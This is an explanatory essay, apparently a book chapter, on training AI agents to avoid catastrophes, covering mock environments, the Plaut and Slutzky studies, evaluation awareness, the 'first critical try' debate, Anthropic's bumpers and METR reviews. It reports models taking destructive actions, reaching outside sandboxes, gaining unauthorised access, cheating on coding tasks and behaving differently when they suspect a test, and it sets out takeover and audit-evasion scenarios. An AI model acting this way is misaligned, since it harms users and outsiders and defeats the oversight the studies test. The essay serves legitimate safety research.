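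Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published the month before, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Reading more about disasters would not have helped in those cases. Developers also have to train the disposition to avoid such actions, which usually requires examples of the harmful behaviour.

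### Copied systems, simulated tools and a judge

Developers get those examples from mock environments. To train an agent not to destroy files, for instance, they might proceed as follows:

1. Engineers copy a company's file system, replace the private data with invented data, and add some old-looking files that a colleague still needs.
2. The agent receives an ordinary request, such as "free up some disk space", and works on the copy.
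3. A second model, the judge, reads the full record of what the agent did, along with a note about the colleague's files, and gives it a score.
4. Training makes the behaviour in high-scoring runs more likely and the behaviour in low-scoring runs less likely. The engineers then reset the copy.

If a tool is difficult to copy, another language model can simulate it. In ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, the agent writes a command and an "emulator" model writes what the real tool would have returned. The clinic in the metformin example existed only as text written this way. An emulator is a world model, so it can make the same sorts of mistakes as the world models described earlier. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that even the safest agent in the original ToolEmu tests failed 23.9% of the time, and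 that 68.8% of the failures identified in those tests would be risks in the real world. Training against the rest could make an agent cautious about the wrong things.

Training an agent in a copy of a system limits the damage from violations, although a violation still has to occur before the judge can penalise it. Developers could avoid the sim-to-real gap by training on live systems, but each violation would then destroy real files, and the agent would make its worst mistakes early, before it had learned from them. Copies also let every attempt start from exactly the same state, which makes it easier to tell whether the agent's choices or the circumstances led to a better score.

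Keeping a mock environment separate from the real world takes constant care. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement-learning environments, and found no other incidents as severe.

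All four incidents occurred in tests. The same mistake in a training environment could have exposed outsiders to many more attempts, and training might have rewarded the successful ones. AISI now argues that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves, and it no longer routinely allows internet access in its hacking tests.

Mock hacking exercises reward a model for successfully attacking simulated targets. After practising on many such targets, the model might come to treat anyone it encounters as part of the exercise. This unwanted lesson would fit the invalid reasoning that Järviniemi and colleagues observed, but it is only a possible explanation.

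### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Developers usually keep training an agent to be more useful after it has become safe. Earlier research on chat models found that even harmless further training could weaken their safety, and Plaut used the ToolEmu tasks to test whether the same happens to agents. Most of these tasks are legitimate requests that a hasty agent could carry out in a harmful way, so refusing is not always safe. In one, a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building.

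An evaluator model scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, from 0 to 3 for helpfulness. Typical scores were:

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Looks up the missing information, then completes the task safely | 3 | 3 |

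To create training data, Plaut ran 27 language models on all 144 tasks, which gave 3,888 runs. He then paired runs of the same task whose scores differed by at least two points. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes a model more likely to produce the better run in each pair and less likely to produce the worse one. A setting called β limits how far the model moves from its starting version.

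Runs were scored from 0 to 3, and the two runs in each safety pair differed by at least two points, so the worse run must have scored 0 or 1. Every safety pair therefore contained a simulated violation or a serious risk of one. But the worse run usually came from another model, so the agent could learn from the mistake without making it. Robots can learn from each other's mistakes in a similar way through the database of catastrophic actions described earlier.

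Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. He trained each on 72 of the tasks and tested it on the other 72, using three random splits. He used two evaluators and always tested a model with the one that had not scored its training data, so that a model couldn't do well just by learning one evaluator's quirks.

Before this training, all four models were unsafe, with average safety scores between 1.39 and 1.74, even though their developers had already given them safety training. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for missing information, as did the 15 other open-weight models. So training a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation may do little to make it careful with tools. After Plaut's safety training, the metformin agent asked the user to confirm the new dose.

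To measure how much of the improvement survived, Plaut calculated

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

- S_both is the average safety score after safety training followed by helpfulness training.
- S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone.
- S_safe is the score after safety training alone.

For example, if S_help were 1.4, S_safe 2.4 and S_both 2.24, persistence would be 0.84/1.0, or 84%. The measured average was also 84% at both values of β that Plaut tried. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, and the excess over 100% is probably noise. When safety training came second instead, the models kept on average only 11% of their helpfulness gains at one value of β and 4% at the other.

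This is encouraging, because the earlier experiments on forgetting gave reason to expect a much larger loss. Plaut suggests that safe behaviour may also be close to the best nearby option for helpfulness, in which case further training would change it little. But the helpfulness training may have been too weak to change much. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out, and that explanation would also fit the near-total loss of helpfulness when the order of training was reversed.

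The result also covers only one set of tasks, one training method and small models that were well behind the best available. DPO learns from fixed records, whereas an agent that kept learning by trial and error could discover that skipping a check saves time and be rewarded for it repeatedly, so its safety might erode faster.

Other benchmarks might give different results. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Agreement between the benchmarks was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. They also found that an agent's apparent safety depends on how realistic the environment is.

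Plaut's models also became less helpful as they became safer. Across all training orders, the change in safety accounted for 77% of the variation in the change in helpfulness. None of the models learned to be both safe and helpful by looking up missing information first, even though the training data contained good examples, such as runs by GPT-5.1. A company that wants a more helpful agent may therefore be tempted to give up some of the safety it has just trained.

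### Why safe behaviour transfers poorly to new tasks

A developer can't build a mock environment for every task an agent will meet. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) try to explain why agents often learn to carry out new tasks but not to do so safely. They argue that how to complete a task safely depends on its details in a more complicated way than how to complete it at all.

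For example, if the delivery robot's destination desk moves by one metre, the shortest route to it changes by about a metre. But if the route must also stay well away from the stairwell, the same move might make it better to go round the other side. A robot that has practised safe routes to several desks could then choose completely the wrong route to the next one.

Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of machines whose next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and an outside disturbance such as wind. The task specifies which deviations to penalize. For each task, control theory provides two controllers. The ordinary controller is best if the designer ignores the worst disturbances, and the safe controller performs best against the worst disturbance up to a given total size.

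They then compare how much each controller can change when the task changes by one unit, which is the same kind of quantity as L in the mentor's guarantee. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, L for the safe controller is at least some factor times L for the ordinary one. Depending on the machine, that factor can be arbitrarily large. If L is ten times larger, practice on one task guarantees the same accuracy only for tasks a tenth as far away. For other machines the factor is below 1, so the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder to transfer, but in their simulations L was consistently larger for the safe controller.

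In three experiments, a learner imitated either a teacher that took safety into account or one that ignored it. The table gives the average difference between the learner's behaviour and its teacher's. The units differ between experiments, so the numbers are comparable only within each one.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple machine, perfect training data | Safe | 0 | 1,265.5 |
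| | Unsafe | 0 | 14.2 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden areas | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the customer-records experiment, a language model with about a billion parameters learned to imitate GPT-5.2 in a simulated web browser. A typical task was to create a customer account from a name and email address. GPT-5.2 acted as two teachers. The safe teacher had instructions to follow rules such as telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. The unsafe teacher did the same tasks without the rules. The learner imitated both about equally well on the tasks it had practised. On new tasks, its error rose by 57% when imitating the safe teacher and 7% when imitating the unsafe one.

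That difference is larger than the variation between repeated trials. But the error measures how far the learner departed from its teacher, and some departures are harmless, so it doesn't show how many rules the learner broke. The learner was also tiny by current standards, and a larger model might work out what the rules require in a new task. Finally, Slutzky and colleagues tested imitation rather than training with penalties. An agent trained with penalties probably faces a similar difficulty, because it also has to guess what is safe in tasks it has not practised.

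Plaut's models, by contrast, became safer on tasks they had not practised. One likely reason is that asking before acting makes an agent safer on most ToolEmu tasks, so the agent doesn't have to learn what safety requires in each one. This habit would prevent many catastrophes, but it helps less where waiting is dangerous, as with the burning building.

### When the model recognises a test

Another problem is that capable models can often tell when an environment is a mock. Suppose one policy never deletes a colleague's files, and another leaves them alone only when the environment looks like a test. If every training environment looks like a test, both policies take the same actions and receive the same scores. Training then can't favour the first over the second, whether or not the model is trying to deceive anyone.

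More realistic environments help because if the model mistakes one training environment in ten for a real one, the second policy does harm in those environments and receives a penalty.

It now seems common for models to recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have considered this without believing it. A model that suspected a test just as often during real work would have no reason to behave differently there, so the difference between its rates of suspicion in tests and in real work would be more informative.

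In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own audits, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Another model produced the scores, which do not show whether the awareness made the behaviour better, worse or just different. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or no estimate of that effect.

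This makes the latest sandbox results difficult to interpret. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 but has weaker restrictions on cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

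This behaviour became about twelve times less common in this test between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but the results don't establish its rate in real work. Suppose a model reaches outside its sandbox in 1% of the environments it thinks are tests and 20% of those it thinks are real. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, although its rate in real work could be 20%. These numbers are invented, but the published results don't rule them out. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2 says it suspects it is being tested more often than other recent Claude models do, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

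Some evidence suggests that test awareness does not explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox, although awareness of a test affected its choices in fewer of the audit transcripts (36%). This evidence is weak because the audits and the sandbox were different tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test.

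Even if the measured rate of 3.1% carried over to real work, it would be far from "never once", because an agent may meet many such situations.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. Mythos 5 reasoned that a situation was simulated when it involved real people.

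### Explaining principles instead of penalising each violation

Developers can also train a model on the reasons some actions are wrong. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses in training. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

A developer could penalise an agent each time it deletes a colleague's files, overwrites a backup or closes somebody's account. But the agent, or another model, must first do each of these things in a mock environment. The developer could instead train the agent on an explanation of why it should check before doing anything it can't undo. No violation has to occur first, and the agent can use its knowledge from pretraining to work out which actions the principle covers.

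A principle can also directly address the problem of agents recognizing tests. The constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. It also says, in a passage that cheema quotes, that the prudent course is "to behave as if the consequences may be real".

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) provides some evidence that principles can carry over to new situations. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. This comparison is between the model before and after training, so it does not show that explained principles work better than penalties. The researchers also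 found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested, and could not rule out that this explained part of the fall.

Claude's record is mixed. Mythos 5 came out about five months after the constitution, but in AISI's exercise it could still attack people after reasoning that they were simulated, which the constitution's passage about real consequences warns against. Awareness of a test also affected Mythos 5.2's choices in many audits, although some of those choices may have been harmless, such as mentioning that it suspected a test. If both models trained on the constitution, as seems likely, then explaining a principle did not reliably make them follow it, though penalties might not have done better.

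Explanations also don't ensure that an agent will recognize when a principle applies. An agent may accept that it should never destroy a colleague's work and still not know that an old-looking folder belongs to a colleague. The coding agents that followed every rule in the earlier maintenance tasks provide little evidence about how well principles work in general, because someone had already worked out what safety required in each task.

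A developer could test whether explanations generalise better than penalties by training one copy of a model on principles and another with penalties for specific violations, then testing both on kinds of harm that neither had encountered. The tests would have to be realistic enough that neither copy could tell them from real work.

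## Failures that allow no second attempt

When a delivery robot falls down the stairs, its builders can examine the wreck, correct the training and send out another robot. If an AI system killed everyone or took permanent control of the world, nobody could correct the training and try again. The builders are therefore much like a robot that has never fallen, because they could learn this lesson only from the event they most need to avoid.

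In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its future. People learned to manage epidemics and car accidents because these happened many times and left survivors. Existential risks, Bostrom argues, offer "no opportunity to learn from errors", so societies must foresee them and pay for prevention before one has ever happened. One of his examples is a superintelligent machine, far more capable than any person, whose programmers mistakenly gave it the wrong goals.

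Bostrom also mentions two risks that people could learn about without first suffering the catastrophe. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists could use physics to answer that question, and they now know that ignition was impossible. Small meteors also strike the Earth often enough to help researchers estimate the chance of a large impact. Bostrom adds that most serious existential risks have no such precedent.

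### What people mean by a first critical try

In AI safety, the first critical try is the first attempt at something whose failure would prevent any further attempt. People who argue about it often mix up three claims:

- The critical attempt has to succeed, because nobody can repeat it.
- Developers can learn nothing useful before the critical attempt.
- Developers will learn useful things before the critical attempt, but not enough.

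The claim that the attempt has to succeed is true by definition and isn't alarming by itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned. The drinker couldn't learn from a mistake, but a mistake is very unlikely.

Developers can learn something beforehand, and hardly anyone claims otherwise. The disagreement is about whether they will learn enough.

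People sometimes get a complex project right the first time, as Carlsmith notes of the Moon landing. They usually do so by practising in safer conditions that closely resemble the real ones. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back, rehearsing almost everything except the final descent. It is much less clear what an equivalent rehearsal would be for a system that could overpower its developers.

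### Why Yudkowsky expects the lessons to fall short

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for about two decades, set out the pessimistic case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people.) He doesn't consider the problem impossible. With a hundred years and unlimited retries, he thinks, people could solve it. His argument is roughly this:

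1. A developer can't train a dangerous system by letting it produce lethal outputs, checking whether they kill anyone and then assigning a penalty.
2. The developer therefore has to train it while it is too weak to do such harm.
3. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked. Some problems may appear only then, or come back after a fix that seemed to work.
4. Good behaviour learned in safe conditions must therefore carry over to dangerous ones the first time.

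A penalty teaches an agent to avoid a catastrophe only after the agent has caused one in training. If that catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the agent. Training in a mock environment makes the lethal output harmless, but a model capable of causing a real catastrophe may also recognise the mock environment and behave differently in it.

Yudkowsky expects deception to hide other problems. A system has to be fairly capable before it can pretend to share its developers' aims. If deception appeared about halfway through the order in which problems emerge, half of them would first appear after developers could no longer trust the behaviour they observed. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in weaker systems, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked in stronger systems.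 Yudkowsky makes clear that the halfway point is a guess, so this is a reason to expect some late surprises, not an estimate of how many.

In 2026 he returned to the subject with examples from engineering. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Engineers had built the lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could fix problems after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

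In 1993, NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours most likely leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the spacecraft prepared to use its engine. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics extremely well. That knowledge kept the mission from failing much sooner, but it didn't prevent the loss of the spacecraft.

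Viking 1 is the weaker of the two examples because a test on a copy of the lander might have caught the error before NASA sent the update. On Mars Observer, the fault apparently needed months of weightlessness to develop, which no laboratory on Earth could provide. Yudkowsky chose both missions because they failed, so they show that careful preparation can fall short, but not how often it does. Many other probes reached their destinations. But NASA understood its valves far better than AI developers understand what goes on inside their models.

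### What smaller failures can teach

Paul Christiano, who proposed the adversarial game described earlier, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that the critical attempt has to succeed, but expects developers to learn a great deal from experiments and smaller failures first. He also accuses Yudkowsky of often treating "you get one critical try" as if it meant "you can't learn anything before it". Yudkowsky rejects that reading in his later essay. He compares the situation to that of France, which learned a lot from the First World War and built strong fortifications, but had no chance to rebuild them after Germany came through the Ardennes forest.

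Christiano also doubts that training has to jump straight from weak systems to dangerous ones. Developers can keep training as capability gradually rises, so each system only needs to behave well in conditions slightly different from those the previous one faced. A similar assumption lets an agent apply a mentor's advice about one situation to a nearby one.

Pointing to gradual progress is a good reply to the claim that everything changes at once, but gradual progress can still abruptly change what a system can do. If one model would fail at a takeover and the next would just succeed, the two may be almost equally capable, but only the second has ever had the opportunity. The delivery robot had the same difficulty at the stairwell, where one step separated ordinary floor from a catastrophe.

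Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, he says, the outcome is already fatal, so the problems hidden behind it make no difference. If they solve it, they can then study those problems. These later problems therefore lower the overall chance of success less than Yudkowsky's argument suggests, although developers would still need time to deal with them.

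Sam Marks, another AI researcher, suggests in a comment on Christiano's reply that systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five successive models has a 30% chance of trying to deceive its developers and getting caught. If these chances are independent, developers have an 83% chance of getting at least one warning. The chance would be lower if the models shared whatever made them cautious. The sandbox escapes at OpenAI partly support his suggestion, because they exposed bad behaviour while people could still stop it.

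Christiano thinks the larger obstacle is institutional. Engineers usually settle their disagreements when a product fails, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the aims its developers intend, so product failures won't force them to solve it in time. Marks is less sure, because nobody can sell software for running a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. Both could be right, since a company has good commercial reasons to fix an agent that regularly deletes customers' files, but customers won't notice a tendency that the agent has never had an opportunity to act on.

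### A disagreement about how much carries over

Both sides of this exchange accept that a critical try may happen and that developers can experiment beforehand. Several people who followed it concluded that the two sides disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still hold for dangerous ones. That proportion can't be estimated from stories about spacecraft and fortresses.

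Yudkowsky's comparison with money shows why this is hard to measure. Lending an employee ten dollars won't reveal whether they would steal a billion, because an honest employee and a dishonest but patient one would both repay the ten. The employer is therefore in the same position as the robot in front of the unopened door.

The comparison leaves out some advantages developers have. They can run the same model thousands of times, alter its inputs and inspect its internal activity. They can also train models to have a known fault and check whether their methods detect it. Developers could use this kind of outside information to tell the two employees apart without a billion-dollar loan. No one yet knows how well these methods work on systems more capable than their testers.

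### Preventing any system from having decisive power

Carlsmith looks for ways to avoid the critical try instead of passing it. He defines it as the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, and distinguishes several ways of reaching that point:

- **One system could take over by itself.** Carlsmith thinks people should work to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system, and that they plausibly could.
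- **Several systems could take over by cooperating.** This is harder to prevent, because people may need powerful AI systems to defend against other powerful AI systems. A company might need an AI security team to stop an AI hacker, but together the hacker and the security team could be unstoppable. Closing off private channels between them would help, at least until they are far more capable than people.
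- **Many systems could take over without cooperating, if they all seized power at about the same time.** Cutting communication would not prevent this. A war could give them all the same opportunity, or one system's visible attempt could encourage the rest. If the attempts came months apart, people would have more time to deal with each one.

If no single system has decisive power, people survive a failed takeover and can study it. The critical try could then become an ordinary, though very serious, accident.

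Yudkowsky objects that such a plan is itself a critical try, because if the whole arrangement fails, nobody will be able to design another. That is true, but the plan still has some use because people can test parts of it separately, for example by checking whether one model reports another's misconduct. The remaining danger is that all the systems fail for the same reason, which is more likely if they were trained similarly.

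### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has run n times without a catastrophe. With the earlier formula for rare catastrophes, a developer can work out how high its failure rate p could still be. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean record is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure.

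The rule applies only if the system will work in the same conditions as the ones in the trials. If a fraction f of the situations after deployment are of a kind that never occurred in testing, the trials place no limit on failures there, and the upper bound becomes

(1 − f) × 3/n + f

If 1% of situations are new in the respect that matters (f = 1%), 3,000 trials without a failure put the upper bound on the chance of failure at about 1.1%. A thousand times as many trials would lower it only to 1.0%. In a critical try, every situation may be new in that respect, because the system has never before had the power to cause the catastrophe. In that case f is 1 and the bound is 100%. Failure may still be unlikely, but counting trials can't rule it out, so any confidence has to come from reasons to think that what the system learned earlier still applies.

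A record with no failures is also harder to interpret if a failure would have killed the people who keep the record. Anyone who looks for past human extinctions will find none, whether the risk was high or low. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence.

Passing the first critical try may not end the danger. Developers could then build a more powerful system, or a competitor could build its own. As with the agent that had to survive every step, the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each try. The table compares three cases in which the first try carries a 1% risk and the tries are independent.

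| Critical attempts | Risk stays at 1% | Risk falls slowly: 1/100, 1/101, 1/102, … | Risk falls faster: 1/100, 1/121, 1/144, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% survival | 91% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 90% |

In the middle case, every attempt is safer than the one before, but the chance of surviving still approaches zero. In the last case, the chance of surviving never drops below 90%, because the risks, whose denominators are the squares of 10, 11, 12 and so on, shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Making each new system a little safer than the last isn't enough unless developers eventually stop making critical attempts.

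The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. Suppose the 1% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a certain kind of training ever produces a model that secretly seeks power. If the first model trained this way doesn't secretly seek power, similar ones probably won't either, and the total risk might stay close to 1% over many attempts. If each new model differs in some important way, the table is more accurate.

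### Anthropic's bumpers

AI companies do rely on trial and error, and Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) openly defends it. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The proposal concerns early AGI systems, roughly as capable as human experts. It assumes that researchers won't understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to predict whether a particular training run will succeed, but that they can detect a failure before it causes irreversible harm. Developers would work as follows:

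1. Train the model to be helpful, honest and harmless with existing methods.
2. Audit it at several points with many different methods, such as inspecting its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If an audit finds a warning sign, look for the cause, for example in the training data or the rewards.
4. Go back to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again.
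5. Once the model appears well aligned, deploy it gradually and keep monitoring. If a serious warning sign appears, return to step 3.

As a small example, early tests of Claude 3.7 showed that it sometimes cheated on programming tasks to get a higher score. Anthropic changed the training and partly fixed the problem.

Several imperfect audits could be very effective together. If each of six methods catches half of all misaligned models, and their mistakes are independent, only one such model in 64 gets past them all. But if every method depends on the model not realising it is being tested, a model that can recognise tests could get past all six.

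Anthropic's main worry about its own proposal is that repeating the same audits selects for models that can pass them. A simple calculation shows how this can happen even if no model learns to cheat. Let a be the share of training attempts that produce an aligned model, and d the share of misaligned models that the audits catch. If the audits never reject an aligned model and the developer stops at the first one that passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is

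(1 − a)(1 − d) / [a + (1 − a)(1 − d)]

| Training attempts that produce an aligned model | Audits catch 90% of misaligned models | Audits catch 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% |

The same audits can therefore be reassuring or nearly useless, depending on how often the training works. Developers don't know how often it does, but the number of rejected models is a clue. With audits that catch 90%, the first pass takes about two attempts on average in the top row and nine in the bottom row. A model that passes after many failures deserves more suspicion than one that passes at once, unless developers found and fixed the cause of the failures. Anthropic thinks that excellent versions of all its proposed audits might withstand thousands of rounds, while two or three audits could fail after a handful.

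The proposal acknowledges other weaknesses:

- Many warning signs will be ambiguous, because a harmful action in a test may be an honest mistake.
- Each new attempt may mean discarding expensive training, which competition could discourage.
- If researchers deliberately build misaligned models and the audits catch them all, this is only indirect evidence, because other kinds of misaligned model might still get through.
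- Once systems are much better than people at reasoning, existing training methods may stop working, and the systems may find ways past the audits that no human tester would think of.

Because of that last weakness, the proposal is not presented as a solution to the problem Yudkowsky describes. Anthropic hopes that reasonably trustworthy systems at about human level will speed up safety research before much stronger ones arrive. This is a sensible use of the period in which mistakes are still survivable, but it depends heavily on knowing when that period ends. Like Viking 1, the proposal is also vulnerable to a fault that removes the means of correcting it. The retraining loop can correct almost any fault that the audits detect, but not one that disables the audits.

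### Low risk because of limited capabilities

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. The argument relied partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, so it depended on how much carries over from one generation to the next. The report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A cybersecurity blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

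METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July was low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

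The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto the review's publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

Limited capability is a good reason to expect no catastrophe today. A delivery robot that can't open the stairwell door won't fall down the stairs, whatever its policy. But its clean record is no evidence of what it would do if the door were open, and every improvement in capability weakens this kind of reassurance.

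It may already be weakening in one area. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI systems could take over much of AI research and speed it up. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

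Capability is also becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on its mistakes on difficult tasks and partly on background information, some of it from Anthropic. But the tasks alone could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and METR said it would have to develop more hard tasks to do so.
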